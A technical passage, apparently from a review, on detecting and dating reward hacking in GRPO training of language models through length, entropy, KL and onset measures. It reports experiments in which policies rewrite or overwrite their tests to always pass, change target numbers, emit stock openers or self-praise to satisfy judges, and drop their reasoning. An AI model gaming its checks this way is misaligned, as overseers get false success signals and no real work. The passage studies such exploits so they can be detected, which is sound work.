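where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token under the starting model and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the policy could raise the bonus by repeating itself. The average of $\ell$ went from −1.50 to −0.68, which corresponds to a bonus of about $0.51\alpha$ instead of $0.22\alpha$. Mean length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and a separate score for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

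The share of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Some of that fall is expected, because longer texts repeat more pairs. But the total number of distinct pairs per response, estimated by multiplying the share by the mean length, also fell from roughly 345 before training to 297 after, even though responses became more than three times as long. A direct reward for length did similar damage in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), where the policy wrote repetitive nonsense up to the context limit.

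Total length can also stay level while its parts change. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained an agent against a language-model verifier, and its reward rose from about 0.54 to 0.73. Tokens per conversation changed by only 1%, but the agent spent 42% fewer tokens on thinking, and self-correction phrases fell from 19.7 to 8.0 per attempt. GPT-5 preferred the trained agent in 22 of 30 comparisons, so this was probably not an exploit, but a policy that learned to skip its reasoning and embellish its answer could produce the same flat length curve. Logging thinking and answer tokens separately would reveal the change.

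### Length before accuracy

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides some direct evidence that response length can fall before accuracy does. Some of its experiments train a small mathematics model on one problem at a time, including a geometry problem that the model rarely solved. In one rewarded response to that problem, the model wrote only the boxed answer, 40, with no reasoning. The verifier checked only the final answer, so GRPO reinforced answering without reasoning.

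| Measure | Step 1 | Step 58 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 510.7 | 45.7 | −91% |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 65.0% | 48.4% | −26% |
| Accuracy on AMC | 39.8% | 25.3% | −36% |
| Accuracy on OlympiadBench | 30.7% | 21.9% | −29% |

Most of the fall in length happened in the first 20 steps, before benchmark accuracy dropped. The paper concludes that length can serve as an early warning. A poisoned training example caused the fall, not a language-model judge, and the rewarded answer was correct. The result suggests that length changes quickly when a policy learns to skip its reasoning, but it doesn't test whether length gives warning of a judge's false positives.

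The drop in length probably showed up before the drop in accuracy partly because length can be measured more precisely. A score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so accuracy has to fall by several points before the drop is clear. The mean length of a thousand responses has a much smaller error relative to a change of this size. Accuracy was also less sensitive to the problem, since the model could still answer nearly half of MATH-500 correctly with a tenth of the text.

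False alarms are a serious problem for this signal. In the same paper, training on easy problems also led to shorter responses, but the model had learned to answer more directly, and its average benchmark accuracy rose from 30.9% to 33.6%. Length also doesn't always change first. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports occasional collapses in which accuracy and length changed sharply together, often after the reasoning had become visibly odd while the final verdict was still correct.

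### Counting very short responses

When an exploit produces short responses, mean length is slow to fall because a few responses without solutions hardly change the average of a thousand. The number of very short responses should rise sooner. The calculation below, which is not a published result, uses the growth model with two behaviours to estimate how much sooner.

Assume that each step has 1,024 responses. Honest attempts average 500 tokens, with a standard deviation of 300, and an exploit has 5. If $p$ is the share of exploits, then

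$$\text{mean length} = 500 - 495\,p$$

Chance alone moves this mean by about $300/\sqrt{1024}$, or 9.4 tokens. A response counts as very short if it has fewer than 20 tokens, and we assume that no honest attempt is that short. As before, the first column gives time as a fraction of the time it takes for half of all responses to become exploits.

| Time | Exploit share $p$ | Mean length | Very short responses in the step |
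|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 500 | 1 |
| 26% | 0.6% | 497 | 6 |
| 33% | 1% | 495 | 10 |
| 60% | 6% | 470 | 61 |
| 68% | 10% | 451 | 102 |
| 100% | 50% | 253 | 512 |

When a step usually has one very short response, chance produces six or more in fewer than one step in a thousand. A similarly unlikely drop in mean length is about 28 tokens, which happens only when almost 6% of responses are exploits. If half of the responses are exploits after 100 steps, the count of very short responses stands out around step 26 and the mean length around step 60. Under the squared growth law, they stand out around steps 83 and 98, so the count still gives an earlier warning, but by about 15 steps instead of 34.

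In real runs, the mean may do worse than this. Responses to the same question tend to have similar lengths, which makes the mean noisier. Honest solutions may also get longer as the policy learns. If they grow by 10%, the overall mean will not drop below 500 until about 9% of responses are exploits. The count is imperfect too, because some honest responses are very short. But even if 2% of them are, an increase of about 1.3 percentage points would stand out.

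When a normal solution takes 500 tokens, a 5,000-token exploit in 0.6% of responses raises the mean length by 27 tokens, so the mean reveals it about as early as a count of exploits would. The mean is slow to reveal only short exploits, because replacing a 500-token solution with a shorter response can lower the total by at most 500 tokens.

Other summaries of length are less useful for catching a short exploit. The minimum, which Hugging Face's library logs, drops to 5 tokens whether there is one exploit or a hundred. The standard deviation falls too late. In this calculation, it first rises from 300 to about 338 and drops below its starting value only once 63% of responses are exploits.

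*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) treats a shrinking standard deviation of response length as a sign of shortcut learning. Without a bonus for varied lengths, the policy's mean response length fell to around 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation to between 600 and 800. With the bonus, the mean was 1,500 to 2,500 tokens and the standard deviation 1,200 to 1,400. Relative to the mean, the spread was about the same in both runs, so the smaller standard deviation may reflect little more than shorter responses.

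Counting very short responses is also a way to find the ones worth reading. A person can check six five-token responses against the verifier's verdicts in under a minute.

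## Entropy and distance from the starting model

Response length reveals an exploit only when the exploit is unusually short or long. Entropy and KL divergence depend on the policy's token probabilities, so they can also register changes that leave length alone. How they move during an exploit depends on what the policy ends up writing:

| The policy writes | Entropy | Reward variance within groups | KL divergence |
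|---|---|---|---|
| One stock response | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Rises sharply |
| Varied gibberish | Can rise | Falls if the verifier accepts nearly all of it | Rises sharply |
| Normal answers in a favoured format | Barely changes | Falls only if acceptance nears 100% | Barely changes |

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that entropy can increase while a policy spreads its probability over invalid outputs. If an ordinary solution has an entropy of 0.3 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token, a policy that picks each token uniformly from a thousand options has a much higher entropy of 6.9. The policy in Huang and colleagues' mathematics run wrote both single symbols, which lower entropy, and random strings, which raise it. If 2 or 3% of responses are long random strings and the rest are one fixed symbol, the average entropy over responses is again near the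 ordinary solution's 0.3.

Changes in formatting are even harder to see. In Su's exploited run, 59% of responses had headings. If the starting model used headings in 22% of responses, the rate in the next-highest run, the change would add about 0.3 nats of KL divergence per response and raise entropy by 0.15 nats. Neither increase would be visible when spread over a few hundred tokens.

### One opener, 94% of the time

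For example, a policy might initially write 500-token solutions with an entropy of 0.3 per token, but stop after a stock opener once in a thousand responses. After training, it stops after the opener 94% of the time and otherwise writes the same solutions as before. The opener is four tokens long, including the end marker, and the first token determines whether the policy writes the opener or a solution.

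| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 500 | 34 |
| Entropy per token, averaged within each response first | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Entropy per token, averaged over all tokens at once | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| KL divergence per response | 0 | 6.3 |
| KL divergence per token, averaged within each response first | 0 | 1.6 |
| Groups of eight with eight identical openers | 0% | 61% |

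The two entropy curves differ because the remaining 6% of responses contain almost 90% of the tokens. A program that averages entropy over all tokens at once would log a fall from 0.30 to 0.27, even though the policy now leaves almost every question unanswered.

The KL divergence per response is

$$0.94 \ln\frac{0.94}{0.001} + 0.06 \ln\frac{0.06}{0.999} \approx 6.3$$

The divergence per response can't go much higher than 6.3 nats. A policy that always gave the opener would reach $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, so an exploit's starting frequency limits how far the exploit alone can raise the divergence. The logged curve surges because the response is short. If healthy training also moved the policy by 6.3 nats per response, but over 500 tokens, the average would be 0.013 nats per token. With the opener it is 1.6, about 130 times as high.

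Reward variance is more informative when computed within each question's group of responses than across the whole batch. Suppose the policy gives the same opener as all eight responses to every question, and the verifier accepts it on 90% of questions. The standard deviation of the rewards across the batch is still about 0.3. But if the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, all eight responses to a question get the same reward, so the variance within each group is zero. Even the within-group curve cannot identify an exploit, because a policy that has a 94% chance of solving each question correctly also produces identical rewards in 61% of its groups.

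### Measurements from exploited runs

Zhao and colleagues plot the collapsed run, in which the policy learned to stop after its first line, beside a run that did not collapse. KL divergence from the starting model surged only in the collapsed run, even though the objective included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. Huang and colleagues set the coefficient to zero, so their objective had no term to limit drift.

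*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) shows a similar pair of curves from training intended to make a model less sycophantic. In the first version, reward rose early, then completions shrank to almost nothing while KL divergence climbed. Once the researchers imposed a minimum length, KL divergence stayed almost flat and close to zero. This fits the worked example, where most of the surge comes from the policy concentrating a large change in very few tokens.

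Published entropy curves seem to be rare for runs in which the policy exploited a language-model verifier. Zhao and colleagues don't report entropy, but their list of the final policy's outputs allows a rough estimate. Thirteen openers make up 99.2% of the policy's responses and contribute only about 0.28 nats to the entropy of a whole response, compared with 150 nats for an ordinary solution in the worked example. The estimate pools all the questions, so the figure for a typical question is probably lower.

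Papers also seldom report reward variance, but it can be estimated from the acceptance rate. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, the verifier accepted 69.5% of test responses before GRPO and 99.4% after it. If acceptance were the same on every prompt, the share of groups of eight responses with identical rewards, and therefore no reward variance, would rise from about 5% to 95%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five random seeds. With a second starting model, the verifier accepted 98.8% of responses at the end of training, but only 0.5% were correct. Reward variance would have been the same if the policy had learned the task.

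### Entropy in healthy training

Entropy falls in many healthy runs, so low entropy is not a useful sign that a model is exploiting its verifier. *VIMPO* (2026) shows entropy falling almost continuously in two versions of GRPO with clean rewards, and *STARE* (2026) describes the same decline as common in GRPO-style training. Responses within a group become alike, which eventually limits how many more training steps the policy can learn from. Raising the sampling temperature only delays this.

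Some researchers have even treated lower entropy as a sign of progress. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, describe work by Cui and colleagues from the same year that proposed a monotonic relationship, with lower entropy going along with better performance. Cui and colleagues also derived an approximation for how one update changes the entropy of whole responses:

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{new}} - \mathcal{H}_{\text{old}} \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),\; A(x,y)\big)$$

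Here $A$ is the advantage of response $y$ to question $x$. The covariance is positive and entropy falls when responses that are already likely under the policy get higher rewards, while entropy rises when unlikely responses get them. When a policy mostly answers correctly, its likely responses get the higher rewards, so good training can lower entropy.

An exploit with a stock opener is usually in the first situation as well. The opener appears in only one response in a thousand, but it is still far more likely than any particular 500-token solution in the worked example, which has a probability of around $e^{-150}$. Rewarding the opener therefore lowers the entropy of whole responses from the start of training.

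Entropy can fall even when the reward contains no information. When Chen and colleagues rewarded responses by coin toss, entropy fell, although the approximation predicts no change when the advantage is unrelated to the response. They attribute the fall to clipping, GRPO's limit on each update, which the approximation leaves out. They also conclude that lower entropy does not by itself improve performance.

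Entropy levels in healthy runs vary too much to set a common standard. The first two rows below come from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The others come from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* by Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who used GRPO with test cases as a baseline. They report the average surprise of the tokens the policy wrote, which estimates entropy.

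| GRPO run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one update per round | 0.118 | 44.1% (five mathematics benchmarks) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two updates per round | 0.023 | 44.8% (same) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one pass over each batch | 0.92 | 15.4% (LiveCodeBench) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, three passes, different clipping | 0.66 | 17.7% (same) |

The two mathematics runs were equally accurate, although one had five times the entropy of the other. In the coding pair, the lower-entropy run did better.

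Healthy training can also push entropy up. *VAA-CSEC* (2026) compares two training algorithms under identical settings on correcting errors in Chinese sentences. Entropy dropped quickly with the algorithm that rewards agreement within the group. With GRPO, entropy rose while reward climbed steadily. The paper attributes the rise to the many sentences that have several valid corrections of similar quality, since GRPO then does little to favor one over the others.

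Low entropy does not establish how much ability the policy has lost. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that entropy does not directly show whether repeated sampling can still produce a correct response. GRPO can improve accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the chance of finding a correct response in many attempts. Measuring that chance requires sampling repeatedly and checking the answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that low entropy means the text is predictable under the model that wrote it, not that the text is correct.

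### Entropy as an alarm

Gupta and Joshi advise researchers not to rely on entropy as a sign of whether a run is healthy. They give this advice in a single phrase in a table of reporting recommendations, without arguing for it. Among the sources they cite is Chen and colleagues, whose coin-toss experiment supports the general point but did not involve a verifier that a policy could exploit. The range of entropies in healthy runs is stronger support.

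Practitioners do watch entropy. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) includes a guide to diagnosing broken runs by symptom. When entropy collapses and then explodes, the guide recommends first checking entropy and the standard deviation of rewards, which help to show whether the policy can still learn, along with response length. When reward rises but the evaluation score falls, as happens when a policy exploits its verifier, it recommends examining the separate components of the reward and auditing the policy's behaviour, which help to show whether the policy is learning the right thing. The guide's advice on exploits is therefore close to Gupta and Joshi's.

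Verma's evidence comes from the author's own runs on one or a few GPUs, with programs as verifiers. In one run, a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30, and in another case reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. These cases are useful for anyone with a similar setup, but they can't establish how entropy changes when a policy exploits a language-model judge.

A numerical entropy threshold would be especially hard to transfer between runs. An alarm for entropy below 0.05 would flag the second Qwen2.5-Math run, which was fine, and miss one of Jin and colleagues' coding policies, which they had trained on a reward for its own certainty. That policy's entropy was 0.14 at step 105, and after 40 further steps of ordinary GRPO it reached only 12.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 15.4% for GRPO from scratch. Another policy, trained on a slightly different certainty reward, had an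 entropy of about 0.13 at the same step and recovered to 14.8%. So even within one study, training could do different amounts of damage to policies with nearly equal entropy.

### What a KL penalty can hold back

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the KL penalty the standard structural bound on reward hacking. The penalty's coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward each nat of divergence costs. The growth model with two behaviours shows how much this restrains. If $p_0$ is the starting share of exploits, and $f$ and $a$ are again the acceptance rates of exploits and honest attempts, the best share $p$ under the penalty satisfies

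$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{f-a}{\beta}$$

The table applies this to a behaviour that starts at 0.1% of responses. The verifier accepts exploits 90% of the time. The last column replaces the exploit with a rare method that always gives the correct answer.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Exploit, honest attempts succeed half the time | Exploit, honest attempts always fail | Correct method, other attempts always fail |
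|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 89% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 8% | 13% |

A penalty coefficient of 0.01 has almost no effect on where training ends up, because giving the opener 94% of the time reduces the reward by only 0.06, far less than acceptance adds. A coefficient of 0.1 suppresses the exploit where honest attempts already compete with it. On hard questions, no coefficient suppresses the exploit without also suppressing the correct method, since both are rare at the start and earn far more than the alternative. These numbers are for a penalty applied to the unnormalised reward and to the divergence of the whole response, so they can't be used directly as settings for a particular training program.

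A penalty lowers final accuracy even when the verifier's errors are random. Without a penalty, the analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts the same final accuracy for every positive $J$. Gupta and Joshi point out that this no longer holds with a penalty, because training settles at a point that depends on $J$. A noisier verifier then leaves the policy less accurate however long it trains.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that KL divergence reduces all the changes in token probabilities to a single number, regardless of their direction. A policy can adopt a flattering tone without moving that number much. Their survey reports that policies routinely over-optimise learned reward models even under strict KL constraints. The formatting in Su's run is probably an example of an exploit that incurs little KL penalty. At 0.3 nats per response,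 the headings would reduce the reward by only 0.06 even with a coefficient of 0.2.

Jin and colleagues tested whether a penalty prevents collapse or changes its form. Their result applies only indirectly to exploited verifiers, because they used no external verifier and instead rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for its own certainty on programming problems. They used four measures of certainty. Self-certainty rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform, token entropy rewards low entropy directly, trajectory entropy rewards a high average log-probability for the tokens written, and probability disparity rewards a wide gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens. The entropy collapse in these runs is therefore close to the behavior that was rewarded.

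| Reward | Accuracy, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Accuracy, $\beta = 0.005$ | Length, $\beta = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3% (step 200) | 607 | 13.0% (step 80) | 1,460 |
| Token entropy | 13.9% (step 160) | 8,100 | 12.7% | 1,038 |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9% (step 170) | 8,000 | 14.2% | 1,170 |
| Probability disparity | 13.3% (step 150) | 8,180 | 14.1% | 1,170 |

Without a penalty, three of the four policies ended up writing to the 8,192-token limit. With the penalty, all four ended up writing short responses, down from about 7,300 tokens at the start. Jin and colleagues conclude that in the token-entropy run, the penalty converted one form of collapse into the other without improving accuracy. They consider it beneficial in the last two runs, where some entropy survived (0.145 against 0.006, and 0.318 against 0.005). But accuracy rose by less than a point in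 those runs, which is within sampling error on 279 problems with four attempts each.

The change of form may partly come from when the runs were measured. In the main results, also without a penalty, all four policies produced responses of between 731 and 1,049 tokens at step 100, the same short form in which the penalised runs ended. If the unpenalised policies shortened their responses first and filled the limit only by steps 150 to 170, the penalised ones could have been at an earlier stage. The self-certainty comparison clearly has this problem, since it compares step 80 with step 200. Comparing the runs at equal steps would show whether the penalty changed the form of the collapse or slowed it.

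On a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the penalty again slowed the loss of entropy without substantially improving final accuracy. It might help more with a yes-or-no verifier, whose reward stops changing the policy once the verifier accepts every response in a group. A certainty reward, by contrast, keeps favouring the more certain response until almost no entropy is left. Liu and colleagues' KL penalty gave no such benefit, but their judges scored responses from 0 to 9 rather than yes or no.

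## At which training step exploits appear

An exploit spreads through a policy's responses over many steps, so its onset depends on what share of responses counts as the start. In the growth model's first equation, with the same starting share and exploits reaching half of responses by step 100, they make up 1% of responses at step 33 and 20% at step 80. Someone who searches the responses for a known trigger could date the onset to step 33, while someone who watches the reward curve would probably choose a step after 80. Many reported onsets, such as step 450 in Huang and colleagues' mathematics run, only mark roughly where two curves diverge.

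### A rule for dating the onset

Wang and colleagues identify the step at which an exploit appears with a rule that gives the same result for anyone who applies it to the same logs. Their test environment, CHERRL, trains Qwen3-4B with GRPO against two judges. One scores the response against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The other checks for a single feature, such as a sentence of self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present. The reward gap is therefore 0.5 times the share of responses that earn the bonus.

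The rule uses two signals, each averaged over five neighbouring steps. One is the reward gap, and the other is the share of high-scoring responses (those with a reward of at least 0.99) in which a text-matching program finds the trigger. The onset is the earliest step at which both signals reach their thresholds. Because any one pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, Wang and colleagues try three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the trigger share (15, 20, 25 and 30%). The most common of the 12 resulting steps is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

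A gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means 16 to 24% of all responses earn the bonus. The trigger share is higher because a response with a rubric score of 0.6 gets into the high-scoring group only if it has the bonus.

Five of the paper's authors then rated 120 responses from before, around and after the onset in four of the runs. Without seeing the training step or the reward, they marked the trigger as absent, weak or dominant. All five agreed on 85 responses, and only one of the other 35 was rated both absent and dominant, so people can evidently recognise these triggers consistently. The published results show how often the raters agreed but not whether their ratings rose at the reference onset, so the audit does not test the dates.

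In their coding experiments, Deng and colleagues define the onset more simply, as the first step at which at least half of the responses are exploits. In the growth example, the gap thresholds in CHERRL would put the onset between steps 76 and 83, while this definition would put it at step 100. Their label is also broader than "wrong but accepted", because a response counts as an exploit if it contains a rigged test function, even when its code passes the real tests. The onset can therefore come before checked accuracy falls.

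### Six onsets and two runs without one

Wang and colleagues ran eight combinations of training data and bias, four with HealthBench and four with VerInstruct, a set of writing instructions with checkable constraints.

| Training data | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Stock phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
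| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid three-part structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Polite or reassuring closing | none | | |
| HealthBench | Rigid structure | none | | |

The odds ratio measures how entangled a feature is with good work during the first 60 steps:

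$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{g\,(1-h)}{h\,(1-g)}$$

Here $g$ is the share of good responses (those with a rubric score above 0.5) that have the feature, and $h$ is the share of poor responses that have it. A ratio of 1 means that good and poor responses have the feature equally often. If 10% of poor responses praise themselves and the ratio is 0.53, then 5.6% of good ones do.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the feature that the bias rewards occurs mostly in good responses. A plausible mechanism, close to Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage, is that GRPO then reinforces the feature for the rubric score as well as the bonus. When the feature occurs mostly in poor responses, their lower rubric scores cancel part of the bonus.

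The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but with six runs, chance alone would produce one that strong about one time in 17. The two lowest ratios also belong to the same feature, self-praise, which may be late for some other reason. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with smaller and larger bonuses, and those results are hard to square with the conclusion:

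| Bonus | Odds ratio, rigid structure | Onset, rigid structure | Odds ratio, stock phrases | Onset, stock phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

According to the paper, features with lower odds ratios had later onsets at every bonus size. In these two pairs of columns, that is true only at a bonus of 0.5. At 0.3 and 1.0, the stock phrases had the lower ratio but an onset more than 180 steps earlier. The paper also reports the ratio over the first 30 steps, and with that ratio the order contradicts the claim at all three sizes.

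How easily the policy can produce a feature and how often the feature appears before training probably matter at least as much. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid structure in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. Wang and colleagues suspect that initial rarity explains the two runs without an onset. This explanation fits both growth equations, but they don't report the starting frequencies, and the two runs might also have reached an onset with more training.

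A larger bonus made the stock phrases spread earlier but did not change when the rigid structure spread. The stock phrases reached 20% of responses at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest. The rigid structure reached 30% at step 311 or 312 whatever the bonus, yet its reference onset moved from step 316 to step 262, probably because of how onset is defined. With a bonus of 0.3, the gap reaches 0.08 only when 27% of responses earn the bonus, while with a bonus of 1.0, 8% are enough. Unless the thresholds change with the bonus, a larger bonus gives an earlier onset even if the policy behaves identically.

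The onset of an exploit is easier to pinpoint when the exploit spreads quickly afterwards. With a bonus of 0.5, the stock phrases went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so all 12 threshold pairs gave nearly the same onset step. The rigid structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, so its onset could be placed at step 301 or just as reasonably at step 443, depending on the thresholds.

### Exploits inherited from earlier training

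How often a model exploits its verifier at the start of reinforcement learning depends on what it learned beforehand. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a small contribution from earlier training can matter. In its task, the policy must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 into an expression that equals a target, such as 57. The policy gets one file for its solution and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the reward if the test passes, so it can also earn it by rewriting the test to always pass or by changing the target number. A separate check on the original problem gives the checked accuracy.

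Only two of eight open models learned to exploit this when trained on it directly. The other six then went through a common preparatory stage, fine-tuning on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Every solution that passed the test was kept, including about 190 (1.2%) that passed because o4-mini had tampered with the files.

After this stage, two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, learned to exploit the test in 80 to 90% of their responses. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. In Khalifa and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, although they write that all the models learned to exploit the test within 100 steps.

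The tampered solutions caused the exploitation, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, exploitation stayed near zero and checked accuracy reached about 78%. Fine-tuning on tampered solutions also influenced which exploit the policy used. The 7B model almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned its exploit without this fine-tuning, changed the target number.

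A further experiment used fine-tuning sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20% were tampered. Models that had seen more tampering started exploiting earlier. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of tampered solutions affected only how fast exploitation developed, and all three versions ended with exploitation rates near 80%. This is far above the same model's rate in the main experiment, even though the 5% version had seen only 100 tampered solutions, about half as many as in that experiment. The proportion of tampered solutions seems to matter more than their number.

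These results don't establish that stronger policies exploit more. The models that exploited most after fine-tuning had 7 and 8 billion parameters, but Llama-3.1-8B is a counterexample. The training method also differed with size, because Khalifa and colleagues used LoRA for the larger models and updated all the weights of the smaller ones. Without the fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the test, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did not.

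Gupta and Joshi argue that a policy too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it, which is true almost by definition. Once a policy can produce triggers, further strength can make exploitation more or less likely, because a stronger policy can produce more triggers but also earns more reward without exploiting the verifier.

### An exploit that disappears and returns

*From Rebound to Remedy* shows most clearly how much reward a model can earn without exploiting the verifier. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could overwrite the function that tested their code, though the prompt didn't tell them to. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if the tests passed.

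Many responses rewrote the tests from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests contained real assertions that the policy's own faulty code didn't pass. By about step 10, the policy had largely stopped rewriting tests and was trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, it rewrote the tests again, now using print statements that can't fail instead of assertions, and this soon became the dominant behavior. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

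The onset of exploitation would be step 0 if defined only by how often the policy tampers with its tests, and about step 25 if defined by successful tampering. Also requiring a reward gap, as CHERRL does, avoids placing the onset too early.

Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in between taught the policy what passable output looks like. Their results don't rule out the simpler explanation that the policy had two exploits from the start: a common one that rarely earned reward and a rare one that always did. Reinforcement learning would then suppress the common one while the rare one was still too infrequent to notice. The growth model produces the same dip and return without any learning from honest attempts.

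The reward a model earns by solving problems honestly affects whether the exploit comes back. With easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and did return. This agrees with the experiments in which capping correct responses made the exploit appear earlier.

By the end of training on the harder problems, Phi-4-mini tampered with the tests in 99.9% of its responses to new problems. When it had no access to the tests, it solved 1.2% of these problems, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without the loophole.

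### Steps and responses

The table lists when exploits began in runs described so far and in one other coding experiment. In that experiment, Qwen3-4B could overwrite its tests in much the same way as Wu and Tang's models, but before training it did so, or tried to, in only 0.09% of responses.

| Run | What the step marks | Step | Responses by then, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Rebound to Remedy* | Tampering with tests starts to succeed | about 25 | 6,400 |
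| Coding experiment with Qwen3-4B | Policy finds and uses the loophole | 80–100 | 20,000–26,000 |
| Khalifa and colleagues, after fine-tuning | Exploitation takes hold in two models | under 100 | under 26,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Response length has collapsed | under 235 | under 120,000 |
| Li and colleagues, MATH | Collapsed runs lock into empty responses | about 170 | |
| Huang and colleagues, WebInstruct-Verified | Verifier reward leaves the oracle | about 200 | 1.6 million |
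| Helff and colleagues | Scores with and without renaming separate | about 250 | |
| Su | Verifier reward starts to climb | about 400 | |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | Verifier reward leaves the oracle | about 450 | 3.7 million |
| Wang and colleagues, six runs | Reward gap and trigger share pass thresholds | 68–478 | |
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning judges | Reference score starts to climb fast | 700–1,000 | |

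The step numbers span a factor of 40 at most, and the response counts a factor of almost 600. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per step, so their step 450 comes after about 3.7 million responses. The coding experiment with Qwen3-4B sampled 256, so its policy was exploiting the loophole after 20,000 to 26,000. Measured in steps, the mathematics run took about five times as long. Measured in responses, it took between 140 and 180 times as long. (The figure for Khalifa and colleagues assumes that their batch of 32 counts questions, with eight responses to each.)

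The number of sampled responses determines how soon the policy finds a rare trigger by chance. Once every step contains some exploits, how fast the exploit spreads depends mainly on the number and size of the updates, because sampling more responses per step makes each update less noisy but not much larger.

The size of an update depends on the learning rate, which also differs between studies. Deng and colleagues mostly used $7 \times 10^{-5}$, while Khalifa and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-6}$, less than a twentieth of that. Step numbers are therefore useful for comparing runs with the same settings, but they are little help in judging which of two verifiers is easier to exploit when the settings differ.

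The mathematics run took longer by both measures, probably because its exploit was harder to trigger. The prompts in the coding experiment named the function that the policy could overwrite. The policy in Huang and colleagues' mathematics run had no such hint, and had to produce a single symbol in place of an answer before the verifier could reward the exploit.

### Forecasting the onset

Deng and colleagues tried to predict when exploitation would begin in a training run without carrying out that run. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters in 325 coding runs, which produced more than 19 million responses and used about 9,000 GPU-hours. In most runs the model could overwrite its tests. In 20 others it could instead hard-code the answers to example tests shown in the prompt.

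Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the network's weights. For each training problem, it keeps only the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, an exploit and anything else. The starting values come from sampling the untrained policy, up to 1,024 times per problem. At each simulated step, the program draws outcomes for the scheduled problems, scores each one relative to its group as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

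$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t)$$

where $\Delta_t$ holds how far the log-odds of a correct solution and of an exploit, each against "anything else", have moved since the start, and $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the movement so far, entry by entry, and $b_t$ adds new movement. Both depend on the outcomes that the program has just drawn. SimHack learns this dependence from a few real runs, and repeating the simulation then gives a range of possible onsets.

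For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model and used it to forecast exploit onset in the larger one under eight training set-ups, which differed in problem order, learning rate and number of responses per question. They then trained the larger model ten times with each set-up. The forecast median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between forecast and observed onsets was 0.85. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model.

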